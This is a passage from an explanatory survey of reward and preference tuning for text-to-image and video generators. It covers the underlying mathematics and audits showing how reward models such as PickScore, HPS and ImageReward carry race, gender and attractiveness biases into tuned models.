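Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested selection on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 398 prompts for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions. When the model generated one image per prompt, 41.2% of the images passed both automatic judges. When a vision-language model picked the best of 16, 58.8% of its picks passed both, although 75.6% of the sets contained an image that would have, so it often overlooked a correct image. Selection also slows every request, taking 28.7 seconds for 16 images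 instead of 1.75 seconds for one on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip. Training the tuned model in the same study took about 2,000 chip-hours, but its images take no longer to generate than the base model's.

### Training on scores

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced DDPO, which can train a diffusion model on any score a program can compute. The generator makes a picture in many small steps, each with some randomness, and DDPO treats every step as a decision. When the picture is finished, it gets a reward r, and training moves the weights in the direction

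Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, prompt) × r

where xₜ is the unfinished picture with t steps to go, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises the next quantity fastest. A high reward makes every step that led to the picture more likely. The generator then draws new pictures, and the process repeats.

"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" used small file size as one of its rewards. Captions rarely mention file size, so users can't ask for a small file in a prompt. The paper's method, DDPO, still trained Stable Diffusion to produce pictures that compress well, which the model did by removing backgrounds and smoothing what was left. A reward can therefore change an attribute that captions rarely mention. But this training only changed how the model drew animals by default, and it gave users no word for turning the effect on or off.

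Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted the idea to newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose samplers normally use no randomness after the starting noise. Flow-GRPO adds some at each step in a way that leaves the overall mix of images unchanged. For every prompt, the model draws a group of images, and each image gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

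Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one image in a group of 24 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the successful image has an advantage of about 4.8 and the others about −0.2, so training strongly reinforces a rare success when it occurs. A penalty discourages large departures from the base model.

### Training on preferences

Diffusion-DPO does without a separate reward model. It starts from pairs of images for the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. The program adds noise to both images, and both the model in training and a frozen copy of the base model predict that noise. Let d⁺ be the trained model's squared error minus the frozen copy's on the preferred image, and d⁻ the same difference on the rejected one. Training reduces

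−log σ(−k(d⁺ − d⁻))

where σ converts any number into a probability and k is a positive constant. The loss falls as the model improves on the base model at denoising preferred images relative to rejected ones.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives several reasons for skipping the reward model. Reinforcement learning is unstable and needs newly generated images for every update, and training can exploit the reward model's flaws. Preference pairs, by contrast, can come from any source, including photographs the base model would rarely produce.

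### The ideal behind these methods

Tuning with a penalty has a simple mathematical ideal. For a single prompt, let p_base(x) be the probability that the base model draws image x, p(x) the same for the tuned model, and r(x) the image's reward. The aim is to maximise

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p_base(x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

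*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a constant λ enters to enforce that. At the maximum, a small change in any p(x) makes no difference, which gives

r(x) − β (log [p(x) / p_base(x)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for p(x) gives

p(image | prompt) ∝ p_base(image | prompt) × exp(reward/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The tuned model keeps the base model's distribution and tilts it towards high rewards. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out. Diffusion-DPO uses the same equation in reverse. According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), it fits an implicit reward equal to β log(p/p_base) plus a constant.

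If the base model gives an image a probability of zero, the tuned model does too, since any multiple of zero is zero. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that this holds even when tuning ignores the penalty and maximizes only the reward, because it can still only pick the best image among those the base model can produce.

Images with equal rewards also keep their relative proportions. If a reward model checks only whether the picture shows a mechanic, and men and women pass equally often, women stay at 4.8%. Black and colleagues may have seen this effect when they rewarded pictures of animals riding bikes, playing chess and washing dishes. The pictures matched the prompts better after training, but nearly all of them also became more like cartoons or artworks. One explanation they offer is that the original training pictures of such scenes were mostly illustrations. (The vision-language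 model that supplied the reward may also have found cartoons easier to recognise.)

To change a proportion, the reward must favour one group. If every image of a woman scores Δ more than every image of a man, then

new odds of a woman = old odds × exp(Δ/β)

Raising the share of women among mechanics from 4.8% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 20, so Δ must be about 3β. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million image to 50% requires a Δ of about 13.8β.

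### Why the rare image is so much harder to reach

In theory, the rare image needs less than five times the reward advantage that the woman mechanic needs. The main obstacle is that the model has to generate the image before training can reward it. The next table shows how long the image takes to appear on average, at Bhatnagar's 1.75 seconds per image generated.

| Share of the base model's images | Reward advantage needed for 50% | Images drawn per success | Time on one chip |
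|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 3.0β | 21 | 36 seconds |
| 1% | 4.6β | 100 | 3 minutes |
| 0.1% | 6.9β | 1,000 | 29 minutes |
| One in a million | 13.8β | 1,000,000 | 20 days |

Flow-GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every image gets the same score, because every advantage is then zero. With 24 images per group, about 69% of groups for "mechanic" would include a woman, but only about one group in 42,000 would include the one-in-a-million image.

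Giving partial credit can help. When a prompt asks for a number of objects, Liu and colleagues' reward falls in proportion to the error. If the prompt asks for five cats, a picture with four scores 0.8 and one with three scores 0.6, so training can move the model from three cats to four and then to five. This works only if there are intermediate images and the reward ranks them correctly. If the reward only distinguishes saw-whet owls from everything else, a model that always draws some other owl gets the same score for every picture, so training has no signal to improve it.

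Preference pairs avoid the search because a pair can include a photograph of the right owl. But anyone with enough of these photographs could also train the model on them directly, with the owl's name in the captions.

### Asking for a proportion

Whether a picture shows a mechanic is a property of that picture, but whether a model draws women mechanics often enough isn't. Suppose the reward gives each picture of a woman r_W and each picture of a man r_M. If w is the share of women, the average reward is

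w × r_W + (1 − w) × r_M

This is linear in w, so the best share is 100% if r_W is higher and zero if r_M is higher. If they are equal, every share is equally good, so no choice of the two rewards makes 50% the single best share.

The penalty can hold the share somewhere in between, but the final share depends on the starting share. A bonus of 3β raises the share of women from 4.8% to 50% for mechanics, from 30% to about 89% for another job, and from 90% to over 99% for nurses. A developer could set a separate bonus for every prompt, but would first have to measure the base model's share for each one.

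Flow-GRPO's groups don't solve this. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) points out that a group only provides the average that training compares each image against. Each image still gets its own reward. Preference pairs have the same limitation. If raters choose the woman mechanic exactly as often as the man, the fitted reward is equal for both, and the ideal formula leaves women at 4.8%.

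A reward can ask for variety if it scores a whole set of images. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, give a set credit for each category that appears in it at least once. If category d has probability q_d, the expected credit for a set of k images is

Σ_d [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

For k = 1, the total is 1 whatever the proportions. For larger k, equal proportions give the highest total. If a set already has three men, adding a woman raises the total by a full point, while adding another man raises it by almost nothing. With two genders and four images, a model that draws women 4.8% of the time scores 1.18 on average, and one that draws them 50% of the time scores 1.88.

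To check this without relying on a classifier's labels for people, Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with seven colour scores computed from pixels. They generated 12 images per prompt and averaged the best score for each colour. The average was 0.236 for the base model, 0.227 after training that scored images one at a time, and 0.370 after training that scored them in sets. When they applied the method to perceived race, scoring images one at a time again changed the balance very little.

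*HoloFair* takes a different route to a similar end. In it, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give each image its own reward, but calculate it from the whole group. If n of the N images fall into a category, each of them starts with a reward of about

log [(N − n) / n]

With one woman among 20 mechanics, her image gets about +2.9 and each man's about −2.9. At ten each, everyone gets zero and the pressure stops. (For attributes with more than two categories, the method subtracts an average so that equal shares still give zero.)

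Both methods use software to sort people by appearance, and in the experiments both aim for equal shares for each group. Someone has to decide whether that target suits a given prompt. It may suit "a mechanic", but for "a Nazi soldier" it would produce images like those that embarrassed Google.

### Which gaps could a reward close?

Reward tuning can repair a gap only if the generator can already draw what is missing, at least occasionally and for a suitable prompt. The reward must also detect the difference. If the gap is in how often something appears, the reward must measure that proportion across many images.

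The text encoder also affects what reward tuning can change. *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the encoder turns the prompt into numbers for the generator. If "a brown dog" and "a dog that is not brown" become the same numbers, the generator must draw the same mix of dogs for both. A reward that favours brown dogs for the first prompt and other colours for the second would then push the generator in opposite directions. Real encoders seldom turn two prompts into identical numbers, but the smaller the difference, the harder it is for training to use.

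The table applies these conditions to four gaps that captions leave.

| Gap | Can the generator draw it? | Does the encoder separate the prompts? | What must the reward detect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible but unnamed, such as a cat left of a dog | Usually | Doubtful for positions and "not" | The attribute in each image |
| Named only when unusual, such as women mechanics | Yes, but rarely for the plain word | Yes | The proportion across images |
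| Named by the wrong word, such as "curvy" for fat | Yes, under the other word | Usually | Whether the picture fits the user's word |
| Absent or filtered out, such as a rare owl | Hardly ever | Possibly | Nothing useful until the owl appears |

Reward tuning looks most promising for attributes that are visible in the training images but missing from their captions. The training photographs include plenty of cats to the left of dogs, even if the captions leave out their positions, and a program can check positions by drawing boxes around the animals. For the model to learn what the words mean, some tuning prompts must use "left of" and others "right of", and the reward must depend on whether the image matches the prompt.

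The generator can already draw a woman when someone asks for a "female mechanic", so tuning needs to change its default for "mechanic" alone. The reward therefore has to concern a set of images or a group of people. Training could also change the results for "male mechanic", which has a similar encoding, so developers would need to include that prompt and reward images of men for it.

Euphemisms are harder to judge. In the earlier example, six in ten pictures for "fat woman" looked like diet adverts. A penalty of 2.6β on adverts would reduce that to one in ten. But the other images would still mostly follow the few non-advert pictures captioned "fat", while the 300 pictures of fat women captioned "curvy" would stay associated with "curvy". The base model may often draw a fat woman in an elegant dress for "curvy" but almost never for "fat". The formula applies to each prompt separately, so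 it can't move pictures from one to the other. The reward model may also have learned the same euphemism from similar captions.

A reward cannot replace images missing from the training data, just as OpenAI's reweighting could not restore what its filter had removed entirely. A score indicates that one image is better than another, but it does not show the generator what a saw-whet owl looks like.

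### Where real training departs from the formula

An image generator rules out almost nothing, because random noise gives every possible image some tiny probability. Bhatnagar therefore uses a limit that applies even when no image has zero probability. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the ideal tuned model can make no image more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the base model does. For a one-in-a-million image to reach a probability of 50%, β must be below about 0.07.

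That limit applies to one round of tuning with a fixed base model. Some methods tune repeatedly, starting each round from the previously tuned model, and *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes that the tilt can then accumulate. For example, five rounds with an advantage of 3β each add up to 15β. The model must still generate some images worth rewarding in the early rounds.

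Weakening the penalty can make images worse or less varied. Without it, Liu and colleagues reached the same accuracy on GenEval, but one measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With a human-preference reward, quality held up, but different starting noises produced nearly identical pictures.

Training methods also apply the penalty in ways that don't match the ideal. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) shows that simply adding it to the training of a diffusion model gives a biased result, because training doesn't change how the sampler draws its starting noise. The reward then only shifts probability among images that can come from the same noise. In the extreme case where the noise alone determined whether the mechanic was a woman, the share of women would stay at 4.8% however large the reward.

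The most important departure from the formula may be that one network handles all the prompts, while the formula treats each as a separate problem. Black and colleagues' prompts included "a dolphin riding a bike", which the base model never drew successfully. Training on that prompt alone would have produced no successful images to reward. The results for that prompt improved because the model was also learning from prompts with easier animals and activities.

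Flow-GRPO's gains also extended to cases outside its training. Liu and colleagues trained one version on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, where its accuracy at positioning objects rose from 26% to 84%. After training on groups of two to four objects, the model drew groups of five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. So reward tuning can make a combination common even when the base model almost never draws it, if its parts are familiar and training rewards similar combinations.

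### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reward tuning only reweights what the base model already draws, the base model should match the tuned model on any prompt, given enough tries. Bhatnagar tested this with a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned with Flow-GRPO. On prompts that didn't mention a position, people found a correct image among the first three base images about as often as a single tuned image was correct. On prompts that did, people found a correct image among eight base images for only 52% of prompts, while 92% of single tuned images were correct.

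With up to 128 tries per prompt, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model didn't, and the base model solved three that the tuned model didn't. Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 tries on those 20 prompts, and it solved ten. Most of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. The base model might have solved some of them with a few thousand more tries, so these results don't show whether it produces such images very rarely or can't produce them at all.

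For a reward of 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, the tilt formula predicts that the log odds of success will rise by 1/β on every prompt. The rise averaged 1.80, which multiplies the odds by six, but it varied much more between prompts than chance would explain and was larger where the base model was weaker. The same rise on every prompt would have given 61.5% correct images, but the tuned model reached 68.0%. Simulations suggested that Bhatnagar's method of estimating the average accounted for only 1.7 points of this 6.5-point difference.

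The extra gain seems to come from better layouts. Bhatnagar split the generation of each picture between the tuned model and the base model, using 33 prompts where tuning had helped a lot. When the tuned model ran the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model ran the rest, 89% of the gain remained. When the base model went first instead, only 30% remained. The early steps determine where things go in the picture, which captions seldom describe.

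Wang and Ying found much less evidence of new ability on harder prompts. They compared several tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the base model on GenEval2, which tests more complicated scenes, and used the test's own score to pick the best image for each prompt. With one image per prompt, the official Flow-GRPO model scored 0.235 and the base model 0.180. The base model caught up at about 32 images per prompt, and at 128 it scored 0.685 to the Flow-GRPO model's 0.666. Tuning had improved typical images, but the model had lost some of its rare successes.

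This loss is avoidable. Wang and Ying also trained a version by rewarding each image for how much it improved the best of a set. That version stayed ahead of the base model up to 128 images and reached a final score of 0.700. When they tuned models on human preferences instead, the tuned models kept their advantage over the base model as the number of images grew.

The two studies can be reconciled by comparing their prompts. Bhatnagar's prompts use new combinations but follow the sentence patterns of the tuning prompts, while GenEval2's differ more from the tuning prompts. Tuning may therefore extend what a model can do on tasks close to its training tasks and narrow what it can do on others.

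Researchers have argued over the same question for language models, with similar results. Bhatnagar cites studies in which base models matched tuned ones when given many attempts, and others in which longer training enabled models to solve new problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined 40 problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the tuned model solved more often. It concludes that the tuned model was more reliably using a step its base already had.

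For caption gaps, the most useful distinction is whether the training data lacks an arrangement of objects or the objects themselves. Every image model in these tests could already depict laptops, pizzas, dolphins and bikes, and tuning helped to combine them. None of the experiments taught a model to depict something absent from its training images.

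## Do reward models see what captions left out?

Someone comparing two generated pictures can see that both mechanics are men, even though few caption writers would mention it. But people can't judge every picture generated during tuning, and most of the reward models used in their place began as models trained on web captions. Caption writers' habits can therefore influence the generator again through the reward.

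### How the common reward models work

The simplest reward is CLIPScore, CLIP's similarity score for the prompt and the picture, which uses no human ratings. In theory, it reflects how much more often the text accompanies such pictures than pictures in general. In the earlier example, women are 4.8% of the mechanics in unmarked captions and 45% of people overall, so a picture of a man scores 0.952/0.55, or 1.73, and a picture of a woman scores 0.048/0.45, or 0.11. Tuning a generator on this score would make women even rarer in its pictures for the plain word "mechanic".

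Other reward models learn from people's choices. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, describe a web app where people typed a prompt, saw two pictures and picked one. To make PickScore, the team trained a large version of CLIP further on 583,747 of these examples from 4,375 users. The score s still comes from multiplying CLIP's numbers for the prompt by its numbers for the picture, and training fits

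P(first picture wins) = exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)]

This took less than an hour on eight data-centre chips. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for the original CLIP and 68.0% for people who had not written the prompts. (Guessing scored 56.8%, because the measure gives partial credit for ties.)

HPS v2 also starts from a version of CLIP trained on LAION's English captions. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, trained it further on most of the 798,090 choices their paid contractors made. Accuracy was 83.27% when they retrained 11 of the 24 layers in CLIP's text half, and 82.89% when they left the whole text half unchanged. Fitting the contractors' choices therefore required little change to what CLIP had learned about words from captions.

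*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from BLIP, another model trained mostly on web captions, and was trained on 136,892 preference comparisons. VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), uses no preference data. It turns the prompt into a question such as "Does this figure show 'the moon is over the cow'?" and takes the probability of "yes" as the score. The paper's own version joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model, so it still relies on CLIP to process images.

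### What the raters had to judge

PickScore's users chose the picture they liked better. HPS v2's contractors ranked pictures by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and a clearly better-looking picture ranked above one that fitted the prompt better. For the prompt "a cat with two horns on its head", their guide ranks a well-drawn cat with elf ears above a badly distorted picture.

ImageReward's raters had a more structured task. Before ranking the pictures, they scored each one on fidelity and how well it matched the prompt, and marked problems such as toxic content. Their guide classes prejudicial images as harmful and usually puts harmlessness above matching the prompt. Yet the raters flagged no picture for violating protected groups. This is unsurprising because a picture of a male mechanic is inoffensive on its own, and the gender imbalance appears only across many pictures.

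Comparing pictures also teaches a reward model little about the strongest defaults. If both pictures show male mechanics, the rater's choice contains no information about gender, so the reward model keeps whatever CLIP learned from captions. Raters have fewer chances to choose a picture of a woman when the generator draws men more often.

Training on human preferences also does little to help models with sentences that depend on who does what to whom. Lin and colleagues report results on Winoground, where each item has two pictures and two captions, and a model must match all of them correctly. Guessing gets 16.7% of items right and people get 85.5%. CLIP scored 7.8%. Among the models trained on preferences, PickScore scored 6.8%, HPS v2 4.0% and ImageReward 12.8%. Preference training helps more with simpler contrasts. *DPOK* (2023) compared ImageReward with BLIP on prompts about colours,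 numbers, positions and combinations of objects, and on prompts from real users. ImageReward agreed with human labellers more often in every set, 65–86% of the time against BLIP's 58–78%.

### Pushing pictures towards a higher score

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens to the people in a picture when a program raises its reward. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator's weights alone and changes only the starting noise ε. At each of 100 steps, it makes the update

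ε ← ε + η∇[K(ε) + λR(G(ε, prompt), prompt)]

where G is the generator, R is the reward and λ sets how strongly the reward pushes. K keeps the noise looking random, and η is the size of the step. The three generators in the study each draw a picture in a single step, which makes the method practical.

For one experiment, the researchers wrote prompts that named one of 15 jobs but no race or gender. They first searched for noise that made a generator draw, say, a Black woman when asked for a doctor. Then they raised the reward and classified the new picture. With either HPS or ImageReward as the reward, the classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures that had shown Black people as white. Across non-white groups, the figure was 89.2% for HPS, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for plain CLIP. Pictures of white people overwhelmingly stayed white. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the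 pictures of women into pictures of men, and CLIP changed more than 26%.

PickScore, by contrast, raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, when prompts asked for full-body photographs of them doing things like eating pizza or riding a bike. Bare skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Users' choices may be partly responsible. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts containing sexual phrases from a list and banned some users, but they acknowledge that sexual prompts and pictures remained in their data.

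These experiments show which way a reward pushes a generator, but not how far ordinary tuning would move it. Tuning changes the generator's weights, usually with a penalty that limits the change. The rewards also differed in strength, with λ set to ReNO's defaults of 5.0 for HPS, 1.0 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP. These values can't be compared directly because the scores run on different scales, but they could explain part of the gap between 89.2% and 36.2%.

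The race labels are also uncertain. The classifier compared each picture's CLIP embedding with the average embedding for real people who had stated their own race and gender, so it may share some of the bias it was measuring. The search for the starting noise also used CLIP, and it produced unusual noise. Almost any long optimization might turn a picture made from such noise back into the white doctor the generator normally produces. But when the researchers lowered the reward instead of raising it, images of non-white people mostly kept their original classification, so such drift can't easily explain the whole result.

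### Scores for matched faces

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing pictures, without changing them. They gave five reward models (PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP) sets of images that differed mainly in race or gender, and fitted

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

for each prompt. If the reward measured only quality and match, the last three coefficients would be close to zero. They often weren't, and job prompts produced the largest gender differences. On average, jobs accounted for 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the widest gaps.

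The gaps tended to follow American employment figures, with men's faces scoring higher for jobs held mostly by men and women's faces scoring higher for jobs held mostly by women. The exceptions favored men, whose faces scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs. Gender mattered less in a dataset whose pictures also show uniforms and workplaces, probably because a face counts for more when the picture gives no other evidence of the job.

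HPS and ImageReward ranked images of white people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as one asking for a dishonest person. If the models associated white people with better character, they would score them lower on such a prompt, so the pattern looks more like a general bonus for white faces.

Matched pictures can mislead, however, because making them usually involves a generator or an editor. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) altered skin tone in 54 synthetic pictures and 210 photographs of real faces. In the synthetic pictures, darker skin appeared to raise the score. In the photographs, this effect disappeared, and the score fell whether the skin was made lighter or darker. The scorer seemed to penalise any change to the original pixels. This is a good reason to distrust small score differences between synthetic faces, though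 it doesn't explain why gender gaps would follow employment figures.

### From people's choices to tuned video models

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender bias from raters' choices to reward models and then to finished video generators. Developers often tune video generators with reward models made for still images.

The researchers first looked for comparisons between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman doing the same thing. In HPS v2's data, raters favoured men for 18 of 26 activities. In PickScore's data, they favoured women for 11 of 18, but chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in four.

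The team then generated pictures of men and women in 42 everyday activities and scored them against prompts that didn't mention gender. The first column below is the men's average score minus the women's, in standard deviations. The second is the share of women in videos from the same generator after tuning with each reward, calculated from the published bias scores.

| Reward model | Men's score minus women's | Women in the tuned model's videos |
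|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | | 10% |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 4% |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 39% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 31% |

Each reward model shifted the generator toward the outputs it scored higher. Unlike the noise experiments, this training changed the generator's weights, so the effect reaches everyone who later uses the model. HPS v2.0 shifted the videos toward men and also made people's gender more stable from frame to frame. The proportion of videos in which gender never appeared to change rose from 88.5% to 98.3%.

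The results for race are harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues report that tuning with either version of HPS reduced the overrepresentation of white people. Their scores add up only if they compared each group with an equal share among the groups that appeared. The number of groups fell from four to two after tuning, which would raise that equal share from 25% to 50%. The implied share of white people was 89% before tuning, 87% after HPS v2.0 and 93% after HPS v2.1. For prompts that asked only for "a person", the two models tuned with HPS produced nobody whom the classifiers recognised as Black, Latino, Indian or Asian.

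The two audits also disagree about how HPS scores race. On Cai and colleagues' pictures of everyday activities, both versions of HPS gave white people slightly less than an equal share of the preference, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked them highest. The images and prompts differed, so neither ranking can be safely generalized to all pictures. Tuning can narrow a model's range even when the reward barely distinguishes between groups, so the loss of variety in the videos doesn't depend on resolving this disagreement.

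### Attractive faces

Raters' tastes can also bias a reward independently of captions. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces that they believed a computer had generated. Two faces in every set were real photographs. Half the instructions were to rank by image quality and half by aesthetic preference. Participants then rated how attractive they found each face.

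Even between the two real photographs, people tended to rank the more attractive face higher. This happened with both instructions, though the effect was weaker when the instruction asked about quality. Because people rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, the ranking may have influenced those ratings. The bias also affected simulated leaderboards, where attractive generated faces beat less attractive real photographs by about 124 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

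The researchers then edited 100 faces, changing one of 40 features at a time, and scored the results as "a photo of a face". Attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from HPS v2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPS v3 (0.52) and another preference model, MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30. Editing one feature may change others, but HPS v3's scores also correlated with attractiveness in two sets of real photographs (0.35 in each).

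ImageReward may be less affected because of the instructions its annotators received, which stress matching the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. Annotators also gave separate ratings before ranking the pictures, which may have made them look at each one more carefully. When Mannering and colleagues replaced the generic caption with a detailed one written by a language model, ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness disappeared, while the other models' correlations persisted. But ImageReward also starts from BLIP instead of CLIP, so the instructions aren't the only difference.

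This preference can override what a user asks for. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α initially drew faces that a classifier rated 0.15 out of 1 for attractiveness on average. Twenty steps of optimizing for HPS v2.1's reward raised the average to 0.87. Tuning a face generator's weights with PickScore had a similar effect, making faces more attractive, younger and more often female, and turning some non-white faces white.

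### Telling inherited bias from raters' tastes

Plain CLIP is a useful control because it was trained on captioned images but not on people's preferences. If a bias appears in CLIP, the captions or their images can produce it without preference training. If it appears only after preference training, the raters' choices are the more likely source.

| Measure | Plain CLIP | After training on preferences |
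|---|---|---|
| Men's score minus women's, everyday activities | −0.07 | −0.12 to +0.60 |
| Correlation with attractiveness | 0.27 at most, in either direction | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Non-white people reclassified as white | 36.2% | 76.1% (ImageReward), 89.2% (HPS) |

The preference for attractive faces comes mainly from raters. CLIP's score for "a photo of a face" was most sensitive to other features. It fell with heavy makeup and lipstick and rose when the editor made the face more male. That would fit an unmarked male default, although the earlier tests of CLIP gave mixed results on gender.

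Much of the preference for men in HPS v2.0 must also come from its later training, because PickScore started from CLIP too and ended up leaning slightly towards women. Cai and colleagues confirmed that preference labels can set the direction of the bias by training two reward models from CLIP, one with labels that always favoured pictures of men and the other with labels that always favoured pictures of women. The gender gaps were +1.53 and −0.74, respectively.

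For race, the evidence points to both CLIP and preference training. CLIP turned more than a third of non-white people white without any training on human ratings, which fits its tendency to treat white people as the unmarked "person". Preference training may have added the rest, but the two effects can't be cleanly separated because the push strengths differed and ImageReward started from a different model.

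Raters' choices also depend partly on captions, because the pictures they compare come mostly from generators trained on captions. Suppose a generator was trained on more white faces and draws them with fewer defects. A rater who cares only about quality will then choose white faces more often, and the reward model may learn to score them higher. Even a generator's training pictures may reflect earlier ratings. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined an aesthetics scorer that LAION used to select pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion, and found that its scores reproduced the male gaze of Western art.

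A cleaner test would be to train several reward models on the same choices, starting from different base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) did this for language, using identical preference data and training settings, and still found differences in values that came from the base models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models score text from their own base model slightly higher, whichever preference data they learned from. None of the three image audits made this comparison, but the language results make it unlikely that more ratings alone would erase what a reward model inherited from captions.

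### Can explicit questions avoid the problem?

One reply to these audits is that developers should ask a model specific questions about a picture instead of asking which picture is better. Several recent systems do this. *RubricRL* (2025) turns each prompt into a list of visible criteria. In *Lens* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini checks each criterion and returns 1 if the picture satisfies it and 0 if not. For "three red cups left of a bowl", the criteria might cover the number of cups, their colour and their position. A picture with three red cups on the wrong side of the bowl would lose credit for position.

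Scoring images with a model trained to answer questions improves the evaluation of details that captions omit but prompts mention. Lin and colleagues found that VQAScore, which works this way, got results two to five times as high as methods like CLIPScore and PickScore on tests of sentence structure. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) found that choosing the best of nine pictures by VQAScore improved people's ratings more than choosing by the other scores it tested. A question-answering model can learn words like "left" from its training questions as well as from captions.

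The method helps much less when the prompt leaves the detail out. *WeLM-Image* (2026) writes its criteria from the prompt alone and scores every candidate against the same list. For "a mechanic at work", such a list would probably mention a mechanic and some work, but not gender. Even an unbiased judge would then leave the share of women unchanged, and adding "the mechanic is a woman" to the list would push it towards 100%.

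The judge may also score groups unevenly. Suppose it gives "yes, this is a mechanic" a probability of 0.95 for a picture of a man and 0.85 for an equally clear picture of a woman. VQAScore would reward the picture of the man more, although both pass. Counting only yes or no would remove that gap, but a gap would remain if the judge rejected women more often. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that VQAScore ranked white people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. VQAScore doesn't use preference raters, so this bias must have come from its image model, language model or question-answering examples.

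Euphemisms are another difficulty. A judge scoring the criterion "the woman is curvy" may have learned what "curvy" looks like from the same kinds of captions as the generator. Describing the body shape directly would help, but whoever writes the criterion must first know which meaning the user intended.

Explicit criteria don't necessarily replace taste, either. WeLM-Image uses separate rewards for matching the prompt, aesthetics, lettering and naturalness, so a preference for attractive faces could return through the aesthetics score. Its lettering reward penalises any visible text when the prompt doesn't suit text, so a criterion can cover something the prompt never mentions. A developer could counteract PickScore's effect by penalising unrequested nudity in the same way, since nudity is visible in a single picture.

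## Which gaps have actually been repaired, and by what means?

Several research teams have tried to repair models after training, with clear success on simple prompts. Tuned generators count and place objects much more reliably and depict a wider range of people when the prompt doesn't specify whom to show. The gains shrink on prompts that differ from those used in training. For negation, the clearest results are for CLIP, not the generators that depend on it.

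### Who appears by default

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards equal shares of each gender and racial group. Suppose the model draws ten doctors and nine of them are men. A classifier estimates each person's gender, and the program looks for the smallest change that would produce the desired mix. It draws a list of target labels u from that mix and matches them to the pictures so as to minimise

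Σᵢ |pᵢ − u_σ(i)|

where pᵢ is the classifier's estimate for picture i and σ is the matching. The four or so men whose faces the classifier is least sure about would typically get the target "woman", and training pushes the model to meet the targets. Other parts of the loss keep the faces realistic and keep each picture close to what the original model draws from the same noise. The method sends corrections back through the sampling steps instead of handing out rewards. Like reward tuning, though, it trains the generator on its own pictures and needs no new captioned photographs.

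The team trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others, using the same sentence template for all of them. Their bias score is the average difference in share between pairs of groups, so its maximum depends on the number of groups.

| Groups | One group in every picture | Before tuning | After tuning | Perfect balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two genders | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Four racial groups | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
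| Eight combinations | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Chance makes small samples uneven, so the last column isn't zero. Even a perfectly balanced generator would get roughly these scores with the 60 to 160 images per prompt that Shen and colleagues generated. The tuned model therefore came fairly close to balance on jobs it had not trained on. However, the racial groups are broad. White, Middle Eastern and Latino people form a single group, so the model could meet its target without drawing anyone Latino.

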